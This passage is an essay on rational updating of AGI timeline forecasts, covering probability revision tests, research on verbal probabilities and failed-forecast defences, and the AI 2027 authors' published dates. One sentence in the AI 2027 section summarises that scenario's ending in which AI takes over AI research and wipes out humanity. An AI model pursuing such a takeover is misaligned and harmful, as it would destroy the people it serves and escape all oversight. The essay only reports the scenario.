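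The same belief produces a falling probability of AGI by a fixed date. The chance of AGI within two years is 1 − 0.87², or about 24%. After one year without AGI, one year is left and the chance is 13%. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about the forecasting site, gave a similar example with a ten-sided die. The chance of rolling at least one zero in ten daily rolls starts at about 65% and falls with each day that passes without a zero, reaching 10% before the last roll. Someone who saw only these numbers might accuse the forecaster of updating too slowly.

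### What uneventful years should change

The 13% forecaster treats the yearly chance of AGI as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose instead that the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The expected yearly chance is then 15%, and the median is again about five years away. Now suppose four years pass without AGI. There was an 81% chance of this if the yearly chance is 5%, but only a 32% chance if it is 25%. The forecaster's probabilities therefore shift from 50% each to about 72% for the lower rate and 28% for the higher one, and the expected yearly chance drops to about 11%.

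The median is now about eight years away, so it has moved seven years later in four years. A forecaster who still put it five years away would be ignoring the evidence of four years without AGI, unless other evidence had offset it. With AI there usually is some, since a great deal of progress towards AGI can happen in four years. But the forecaster then needs to say which progress counted and how much.

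A period in which nothing happens is weak evidence for choosing between two theories if both gave the event a small chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares the theory that each new weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of leading Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that there is no chance. Someone who starts with even odds between the two should lower their confidence in the 2% theory only to 48.5% after three weapons and no nuclear strike. People who say "you warned us three times and nothing happened" therefore claim far more than the evidence supports. The same complaint about AGI is stronger against someone who gave it a high chance of arriving in each of the years that passed.

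Short-timeline forecasts rarely give AGI a constant yearly chance. The invented forecast from the end of 2025 gave 10% to 2026 and 20% to 2027. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, they should remove that year's probability and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100%.

| | End of 2025 | After 2026 without AGI | After 2027 without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
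| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | 45% | 39% | 21% |
| Modal year | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Median date | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |

On the day a forecast appears, anyone can calculate how far an uneventful year should move its median, which makes that shift a useful benchmark. If the forecaster moved the median from mid-2029 to 2032 after an uneventful 2026, the passage of time would account for about six months of the change, and the forecaster would need to explain the rest. They would also need to explain leaving the median at mid-2029.

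### Testing whether someone changes their mind too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

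Suppose the probability moves from p to q, with movement measured as (q − p)² and uncertainty as p(1 − p) before the move and q(1 − q) after it. Since q averages out to p, the average movement is the average of q² minus p². The average reduction in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q², which comes to the same amount because p cancels against the average of q. No uncertainty is left once the question has an answer, so the expected total movement over the life of the question is the starting value of p(1 − p).

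The forecaster with a 13% yearly chance and a two-year deadline provides a check:

| What happens | Chance | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in the first year | 13.0% | 24% → 100% | 0.573 |
| AGI arrives in the second year | 11.3% | 24% → 13% → 100% | 0.770 |
| AGI does not arrive | 75.7% | 24% → 13% → 0% | 0.030 |

Weighted by their chances, the three movements average 0.184, and p(1 − p) at the start is 0.243 × 0.757, which is also 0.184.

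Forecasters who overreact to news, or who forget what they knew before it, revise their forecasts too much for the certainty they gain. Those who underreact, or who read everything as confirmation, usually revise too little. Augenblick and Rabin looked for these patterns in 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Excessive revision seems to be a lasting trait, because people who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, but only about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very small trades.

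*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from an experiment and from market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters are like other people, they probably revise their timelines too much after each minor model release and too little after the few developments that ought to change their minds.

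The equality between movement and reduction in uncertainty holds only on average, so the test can mislead when applied to one person. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by some date a 40% chance, then 15%, then 50%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.35², or 0.185, while uncertainty has gone up slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. These revisions look like flip-flopping, but their total movement is still below the 0.24 that a rational forecaster starting at 40% should expect by the time the question has an answer.

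A rational forecast can swing far more than this. Augenblick and Rabin measure total movement as the sum of squared changes in probability. For a question that starts at 50%, they prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of producing total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take eleven swings of 35 percentage points each. Smoothness can't show that a single path is irrational either, because some honest forecasts barely move until the end. They recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about thirteen independent questions that started at 40%.

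Passing the test doesn't prove much about a forecaster's judgment. Someone who entirely ignores a source of news can pass, because their forecasts are the ones a rational person without access to that source would make. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and still fail, by reacting only to the latest news and forgetting everything earlier.

A more basic problem is that many published AGI forecasts are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of averages, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if nobody knows how widely the forecaster's beliefs were spread. For example, an average that jumps between 2030 and 2045 could be reasonable for someone who also gives a small chance to AGI arriving centuries from now. Medians are even harder to test, since they don't have to obey the martingale property. AI Futures Project's record of its lead author's past medians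 consists mostly of single years, so it can't show whether the revisions were rational.

Full probability distributions would help. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) sets out a way to test a series of them from the revisions alone. The test holds the dates fixed and tracks how the probability of AGI by each date changes. A forecaster whose median is mid-2029 should expect their later forecasts to give AGI by mid-2029 a 50% chance on average, even though the median will probably move.

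### How AGI forecasts have actually moved

Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The question has no answer yet, and most forecasters have published only a few numbers. There is only rougher evidence about whether the revisions kept going in the same direction.

AGI timeline forecasts kept getting shorter for a while. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus went from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2025. When beliefs move in one direction for that long, observers sometimes tell the people who hold them to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes this complaint and partly disagrees with it. Forethought describes the Metaculus forecast as falling from about 50 years to about 5 in five years, or nine years per year. Updating all the way would have been a mistake here, because anyone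 who extended that trend would have expected AGI about seven months later.

The forecasts reversed direction instead. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 when 1,499 people had taken part, and July 2032 when 1,741 had.

The long fall was still large enough to raise doubts about the early forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2020 crowd had given a 10% chance to AGI by mid-2032. The later median implies a 50% chance, and by Carlsmith's rule the 2020 crowd should have thought a fivefold rise at most 20% likely. Such a rise would not prove that the early forecasts were irrational. The later crowd was also not quite the same, so some of the change may come from who was forecasting.

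Forecasts in surveys of researchers had previously moved in the opposite direction, toward later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reviewed 19 surveys, the oldest from 1972, about when machines would match people. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070.

Following the same individuals over time avoids the problem of a changing crowd. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* compares forecasts from people who published at least two with similar definitions of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In 2025 nearly all the changes were towards later dates, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The comparison is loose, because its author had to judge which definitions were close enough, guess at some of the ranges and round the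 forecasts to four points in time. It is still evidence against the idea that AGI forecasters only ever postpone. Since everyone was reacting to the same news, a dozen people moving together is closer to one observation than to twelve. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether each revision was the right size.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a companion piece, ends with its author admitting to feeling that they know which way their next update will go. The author takes this as a reason to update immediately. Under the martingale property, that is right only if the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, differs from their current forecast. A forecaster who expects a probable small change one way and an unlikely large change the other way can keep the same forecast if the two balance out.

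The only direct test of momentum, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, checked about 1,000 ordinary yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise one day made a rise the next day more likely. Usually it made a small fall more likely, probably because the forecasts were noisy. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum that disappeared after two days. That is reassuring about Metaculus, but forecasts on a question like AGI can still drift for years without day-to-day momentum. The errors on AI questions don't show an obvious drift either. Of 16 numerical questions in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, eight resolved on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side.

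Even overconfident forecasters can see the consensus move towards them and may feel vindicated. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance, the consensus says 80%, and one forecaster says 99%. If eight of the events happen, the consensus will have moved towards that forecaster eight times, but the forecaster's average Brier score will be 0.196, worse than the consensus's 0.16.

### Revisions that risk something new

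Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to shift probability among possibilities they had already considered. But they often revise because their picture of AI progress left something out, and then they have no earlier probability to check the new one against. The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on the same difficulty in science. He thought that scientists protect a hard core of ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it whenever an observation contradicts their predictions. He didn't regard this as cheating. He called a research programme progressive if the adjustments led to new predictions and some of those came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

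Astronomy has examples of both a successful revision and a failed one. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, and astronomers kept the theory by proposing an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Later in the century, astronomers tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed, which they called Vulcan.

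In a short-timeline forecast, the hard core might be the claim that AI will soon take over AI research, and the date is one of the adjustable assumptions. Suppose two forecasters move their AGI dates from 2027 to 2030. One explains that progress was slower than expected. The other says that AI does well on short coding tasks but loses track of what it is doing on long ones, predicts that it will manage month-long projects by the end of 2028, and promises to move the date to 2034 if it doesn't. If the second explanation is wrong, other people can find out two years before the new date.

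Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has some of these features. Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible. The year did support a steady trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. He considered whether this should raise his chance for 2033, but decided that the disappointing news outweighed it. He also concluded that most routes to full automation before 2028 now needed a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend. Readers can check that claim by watching whether the trend holds.

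Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, so his standard doesn't justify condemning a forecaster for one revision that explains away a miss. Forecasters can also easily meet the standard with predictions that carry no risk. A forecaster who moves their AGI forecast to 2030 and adds that AI will be better at coding next year has made a new prediction, but people who expect AGI in 2060 would predict the same thing.

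## Studies of how hedges are heard and how failed forecasts are defended

Scoring rules and tests of revision depend on somebody writing the probabilities down, checking them against events and accepting the result. Most people who hear a forecast do none of this, and forecasters who turn out to be wrong may prefer not to. Psychologists have studied both groups in experiments on volcanoes, floods, share prices, baseball, climate, COVID-19 and world politics, but not AI, so applying the results to AGI dates takes some judgement.

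### What people hear in "a serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that his own odds were about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

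Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary, in which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, liked "may well" because it gave some sense of the odds. Kent replied that it let them "say something without saying it, in short fudge it".

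His list helps to explain why Greenblatt found Anthropic's prediction so hard to interpret. Kent treated "could" as a synonym for "possible", with no odds attached, while "we expect" was becoming a synonym for "probable". Anthropic's prediction used both. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that intelligence readers and writers generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but often disagreed on the rest.

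In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. US intelligence agencies have official ranges for these words, so the researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. An answer of 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover between them, an overlap of 53%.

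The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats:

| How participants could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little good because slightly more than half of the people who had them never used them. This matters for any forecaster who puts a striking year in the headline and the full probabilities in a supplement. Even when the range was printed in brackets in the same sentence, 18% of the best estimates fell outside it.

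### Who gains from a vague word

Someone who uses a phrase with several possible readings can choose among them later. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested this in accounting, where people often have a conclusion they would like to reach. Piercey expected that someone who made an optimistic assessment in words, such as "somewhat possible", would keep the option of redefining the phrase if things went badly, and that the switch would be hard to catch because the new meaning would keep some connection to the old one. The experiment supported the prediction. Assessments in words were more biased than those in numbers, yet people saw them as easier to justify.

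A company head who says there is "a substantial chance" of AGI by 2027 has the same option.

But speakers can still lose credibility when a hedged forecast fails. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcanologist who forecast that lava from an erupting volcano was unlikely to reach 3.5 km, and then it did. Some participants had read "unlikely", some "20% likelihood", and others both. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but the loss was largest with the word alone and smallest with the number alone. The loss was significantly larger with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone, which suggests that readers focus on whichever comes first.

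Two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of floods and forest fires. A range such as 10–30% protected the expert about as well as 20% did, so a forecaster who is unsure of the exact number can give a range without losing much protection. The format had a much weaker effect on behaviour, making no clear difference to whether participants would evacuate a city and little difference to what they would pay for insurance.

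The expert in these experiments never replied, so they measure how much a vague word harms a forecaster who doesn't try to redefine it. Piercey's result suggests that many forecasters would try.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that the advantage of numbers was narrower than it had looked. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, participants acted on a financial adviser's forecast of whether a share would rise substantially, then learned what had happened. When the adviser gave a low probability and the share rose anyway, a number again damaged the adviser's credibility less than "unlikely" did. When the share didn't rise, advisers got more credit for saying "unlikely" than for giving a number. For high probabilities, using "likely" or a number made no difference, whether or not the share rose.

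Their explanation is that a phrase also carries advice. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like a recommendation not to buy. "A 20% chance" mentions a chance of success, and the advice is less clear. Participants seemed to be grading that implied advice. Once Collins and Mandel took account of how clear the advice was and whether it had worked out, the accuracy of the stated probability had practically no further connection with the adviser's credibility. (Numbers didn't solve the problem of meaning either. In the second experiment participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, perhaps because some of them gave the probability that the share would not rise.)

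This is a problem for a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, the outcome the forecaster considered more likely will have happened. But the closest match in the share experiments is the adviser who gave a low probability of a rise and saw none, and that adviser earned less credit than one who had said "unlikely".

Encouraging wording can damage a forecaster's credibility even more. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, gave 436 people forecasts about how far a flood would spread. When the water didn't reach the forecast distance, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had said it was "not entirely definite". People in a pilot study had read the two phrases as about 80% and 70%, so the first was a slightly bolder forecast, but the tone probably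 mattered more than the ten-point difference. The phrase "a substantial chance of AGI" has the same encouraging tone as "a good chance".

Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and arguments for the advice. Short-timeline forecasts rarely separate the two. They usually come with a reason to regulate, prepare or invest, and a listener who acted on it may judge the forecast by how the action turned out.

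### People don't mind uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people and found that audiences did not demand certainty. In some of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with the help of an adviser. Gaertig and Simmons varied how confident the adviser sounded separately from how certain the advice was. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples. An adviser could sound unsure by opening with "I am not sure, but", or could give uncertain advice confidently by stating flatly that the Chicago Cubs had a 57% chance of winning.

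Participants marked down advisers who were "not sure", but not those who gave a percentage or a range of likely scores. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer uncertain advice to certain advice. However, they disliked "probably" when it came from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, add that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little room for doubt.

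So a forecaster can firmly say "30% by the end of 2027" without putting people off. But the participants in the sports studies judged the advice before the games were played. AGI forecasters face the same audience for years after they give a number, and they will probably change it in that time.

### How a revision changes what people think

When a forecaster changes a number, people tend to expect further change in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, gave 62 Norwegian students an invented climate scientist's earlier and current estimates of the probability that temperatures would rise by 3°C by 2100. The current estimate was always 70%, but the earlier one was 60% for half the students and 80% for the other half. When asked what she would say in ten years, students who had seen her estimate rise answered 75% on average, and those who had seen it fall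 answered 62%.

By the martingale property, both groups should have answered about 70%, her current figure. But real people sometimes revise too timidly, so the students' guess that a second step would go in the same direction may have been reasonable. Hohle and Teigen therefore repeated the experiment with 243 Americans and told half of them that a computer model had produced the forecasts. Participants still tended to expect the trend to continue in the computer version. Across both versions, 71% expected the change to continue, 19% expected it to reverse and only 10% expected no change.

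When a forecaster moves an AGI date from 2027 to 2030, many readers will probably expect a later move to about 2033. They would be partly right if the date is a median, because medians drift later as time passes without AGI. But they would be wrong to expect the probability of AGI by a fixed year to keep falling just because it fell before, unless they had some reason to distrust the forecaster.

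In later experiments, reported in *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) found that people still expected the trend to continue after thinking about reasons for the revision, and even when two different experts had made the two forecasts. The effect disappeared when participants also saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, as in the sequence 70%, 60%, 70%. A forecaster who has revised both up and down therefore has a practical reason to publish all of their past forecasts.

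Participants in the 2019 experiments also penalised a revision. If an event happened, they judged a forecaster who had gone from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than one who had only ever said 40%. Both final forecasts have a Brier score of 0.36, but the reviser's average over two forecasts is better, at about 0.31, because the earlier 50% scores 0.25. Participants presumably noticed that the reviser had moved the wrong way and forgot that the first forecast was closer to the truth.

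Revision can also affect trust in a whole field. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020), ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty in projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying the uncertainty raised support for science-based policy in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could shrink that gain or turn it into a loss of trust. Criticism of the science from Democrats did more damage than criticism from Republicans.

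The psychologist Charlotte Dries studied the same period. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), she describes how scientists and officials left out the uncertainty, and people grew irritated when evidence and guidelines changed and they didn't understand why. In her view, explaining uncertainty does not appear to harm trust. That is more optimistic than Kreps and Kriner's results, though the two are compatible if some ways of explaining uncertainty work better than others. Both point to the same risk for a forecaster who gives a date too confidently and then has to move it.

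### How far Tetlock's experts changed their minds

The best evidence on forecasters themselves comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability judgements from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The experts typically divided 100% among three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

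As a group, the experts did hardly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Many of them therefore had failures to explain. In an earlier article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock reported that experts who were at least 80% confident in a prediction were right only 45% of the time.

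He wanted to know whether they learned from this, and he needed a standard they couldn't dismiss as his own. So for some questions he had experts make what he called reputational bets. They stated how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Bayes' rule then determines how confident they should be in their view once the outcome is known.

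Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory on which a federation has an 80% chance of surviving the next five years. The rival theory gives it 30%. If the federation breaks up, the expert's theory had given that a 20% chance and the rival had given it 70%. The expert's confidence should fall from 80% to about 53%, because 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.16, 0.2 × 0.7 is 0.14, and 0.16 is 53% of their sum. An expert who falls only to 75% has moved less than a fifth of the way. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one Tetlock used.)

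Experts who won their bets raised their confidence by roughly the amount their own odds required, but those who lost lowered theirs by much less than they should have. This failure was worst among experts who explained the world through one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. The foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas and doubted all of them, came much closer to the required change, though they also tended to adjust too little.

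Faulty memory made things worse. When Tetlock asked experts to recall their old forecasts, they remembered giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they really had, an error that could be found only by checking the original numbers. Someone who believes they half expected an outcome sees less reason to change their mind.

The experts took part anonymously, so a failed forecast posed little risk to their public reputations. When they explained one away, they were probably convincing themselves as well as Tetlock.

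### Seven ways to explain a miss

Tetlock catalogued the explanations that the losing experts gave. The examples in this table are invented AGI versions of his seven defences.

| Defence | What an AGI forecaster might say | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I meant if nobody slowed AI down" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand, and it clearly failed |
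| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The shock was large enough to explain the whole delay |
| Almost right | "One company came within a few months of it" | Independent evidence of how close it was |
| Off on timing | "It's still coming, just three years later" | A new date, and a theory that does better than its rivals on what has happened so far |
| Politics, or technology, is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast this sort of thing" | The forecaster gave wide ranges from the start |
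| The right mistake | "It was better to warn too early than too late" | The forecaster kept the warning separate from the probability |
| The improbable happened | "I always gave a 30% chance that it wouldn't" | The number is on record, along with many others that turned out well calibrated |

Any of these explanations can be true. A chip shortage could delay AGI, and well-calibrated 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. Tetlock accepted that experts could sometimes defend such explanations on good grounds, but he was suspicious because of who used them and when.

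A common defence was that the forecast had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power into 1993 pointed out afterwards that hardliners had attempted a coup in August 1991, and argued that a better-organised one might have succeeded. Experts who had predicted the break-up of Canada could point to the 1995 referendum in Quebec, where independence lost by 50.6% to 49.4%.

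The Canadian defence is stronger than the Soviet one. A referendum produces a measured margin, and a swing of less than one percentage point is easy to imagine. The Soviet defence depends on a longer chain of guesses about what a successful coup would have led to. It also isn't obvious that even real near misses should count for much. If the expert had said 90%, a close vote is evidence that 50% would have been a better forecast.

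"Almost" will be harder to establish for AGI than for Quebec, because there is no vote to count. A forecaster could say that a model did nearly everything the definition required, and a critic could reply that the missing part was always going to be the hardest. Milestones help if the forecaster named them before the date. A company that has reached the Automated Coder milestone by the end of 2027 is measurably closer to AGI than one that hasn't.

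### When "off on timing" is a fair answer

Being off on timing is sometimes a small error. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2050. If it arrives in 2030, both were wrong, but most people would say that the first understood the situation better.

A scoring rule can give credit for this without anyone having to accept an excuse. The ranked probability score, in its simplest form, adds up the Brier scores for a series of deadlines, such as the end of each year. The first forecaster was certain that AGI would be here by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and was completely wrong each time, for a score of 3. The second was completely wrong at the end of every year from 2030 to 2049, for a score of 20. The first forecaster's lower score is much better, and spreading the probability over several years would have improved it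 further.

Nobody can complete this calculation until AGI arrives. If there is no AGI in 2028, a forecaster who says "I was off by a few years" is using a second forecast to excuse the first, and could do the same in 2031 and 2034. The defence is reasonable only if the forecaster gives a new distribution and accepts the score on the deadline that has passed. It is weaker when the original dispute was about timing. Many people who reject short timelines think AGI will arrive eventually, so saying that it is still coming doesn't show they were wrong.

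Tetlock tried several ways of separating fair defences from self-serving ones. The simplest was to look at experts whose forecasts had come true. If the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, those who had predicted the party's fall were nearly wrong, and they should have been as ready to say so as the experts whose forecasts had failed, but they rarely were. Another of his articles, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), describes this attitude in its subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

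He also had experts on the Soviet Union read about hypothetical discoveries in the Kremlin archives, some of which supported their view of Soviet history and some of which contradicted it. The experts found more fault with the researchers' methods when the discovery contradicted their view. A reader can test an AGI forecaster in a similar way by asking whether the forecaster would have accepted the same excuse from a sceptic whose prediction had failed.

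Tetlock's third method was to rescore the forecasts, giving partial credit to experts who argued that their outcome had nearly happened or might still happen. The hedgehogs gained most because they used these defences most. Their scores moved closer to the foxes', but the gap disappeared only when he was very generous with credit, so the defences could plausibly explain only part of the hedgehogs' poor record.

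### What a forecaster pays for being checkable

All of these checks needed numbers. Tetlock needed the odds experts had stated beforehand to calculate how far they should have revised their views, and he needed a record of their original figures to catch false memories. If his experts had spoken of "serious possibilities" instead, those whose forecasts failed could have claimed they meant 20%, and some of them would have sincerely believed it.

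The public doesn't reliably reward forecasters who make this possible. Forecasters who lower a probability from 50% to 40% on good evidence lead people to expect 30% next, and may look less accurate than a rival who said nothing until later. If they instead keep the old phrase and quietly change its meaning, there is no revision for anyone to notice. None of these experiments directly compared an honest reviser with an evader, so they can't show which one people would trust more. But they give some reason to think evasion works, particularly while newspapers report AGI forecasts as single years and treat every change of year as a retreat.

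Forecasters can slightly reduce the penalty for honesty by putting the probability in the same sentence as the year, publishing every past forecast, including the ones that moved the other way, and saying before the first revision what would cause one. The last step probably matters most to a suspicious reader, who otherwise has only the forecaster's word that the date changed because of evidence.

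## How the AI 2027 authors' dates moved between 2025 and 2026

The AI 2027 team has published most of its forecasts from 2018 to November 2026. In that period its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their AGI dates about twenty times between them. They moved their dates decades earlier, then several years later, then earlier again, and usually gave a reason.

### What the scenario claimed in April 2025

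AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In late 2025 it is building data centres for a model that will need about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, and in early 2026 AI starts to automate the company's coding. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops the superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder to reach than the Automated Coder. AI then takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, people slow AI down and things go better.

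AI 2027 contained hedges from the start. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess, said it was one of many possible futures, and compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. But they also wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so they can't now say it was only a story. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, asked in Astral Codex Ten whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a roughly 20% chance of things moving at least that fast.

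The authors disagreed about the odds. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he must have given it less than a 50% chance by the end of 2027. In an online comment from around that time, someone who had helped build the team's timelines model wrote that Kokotajlo had been at 50% and ought to be a bit lower, and put their own figure at 20–25%. Kokotajlo's figure was reportedly about 40%, which would fit. Lifland's median was 2031. Alexander wrote that he and the other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So none of the five authors thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

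### The record

In this table, K is Kokotajlo, L is Lifland, and dates are medians unless the entry gives a probability. The AI 2027 team uses AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

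| When they said it | AGI (TED-AI) | Automated Coder | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | K: 2027 | | |
| February 2025 | K: 2028 | | |
| April 2025 | K: 2028; L: 2031 | | |
| July 2025 | L: 2033 | | |
| August 2025 | K: end of 2029 | | |
| November 2025 | K: 2030; L: 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | K: December 2030; L: January 2035 | K: late 2029; L: early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Both about 1.5 years earlier | K: mid-2028; L: mid-2030 | |
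| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | K: November 2027; L: January 2030 | K: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors: 35–65% chance before 2028 | | All authors: probably in 2027 |

When an author gave only a year, AI Futures Project treats it as the middle of that year. On that basis, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by almost three and a half years during 2025. A forecaster who believes the chance of AGI is the same every year would have moved their median one year later in that time, so the rest of the change needs an explanation. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years in nine months.

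Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved earlier in the years before 2025, although anyone who started reading in 2025 would have seen them move steadily later. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, 2029 in 2021, and 2027 by December 2022, after he had joined OpenAI. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he was wary of short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety are selected for believing in them. He moved to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, then to 2038 by January 2024 and 2032 by that December.

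The early figures are less reliable than the later ones. The team inferred the 2070 date from the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave to human-machine parity by 2040, and the 2050 date comes from a 40% chance of much the same thing. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The biggest drop backed by an actual statement, from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, is therefore partly a change of milestone. From 2021 onwards, the record is mostly based on quotations that readers can check.

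Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time left until then shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. A median tends to drift later as time passes without AGI, so keeping his at 2027 for two years means that he counted the progress of those years as evidence for AGI coming sooner.

### The first model and its critic

Kokotajlo dropped his 2027 forecast in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster who worked on the team's model. They estimated when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between such tasks and real work. Kokotajlo said the argument had convinced him, but probably only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) had already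 changed his intuitions.

The team published that method alongside a simpler one based on time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the simpler method, the team started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then calculated when the horizon would reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that length at ten years.

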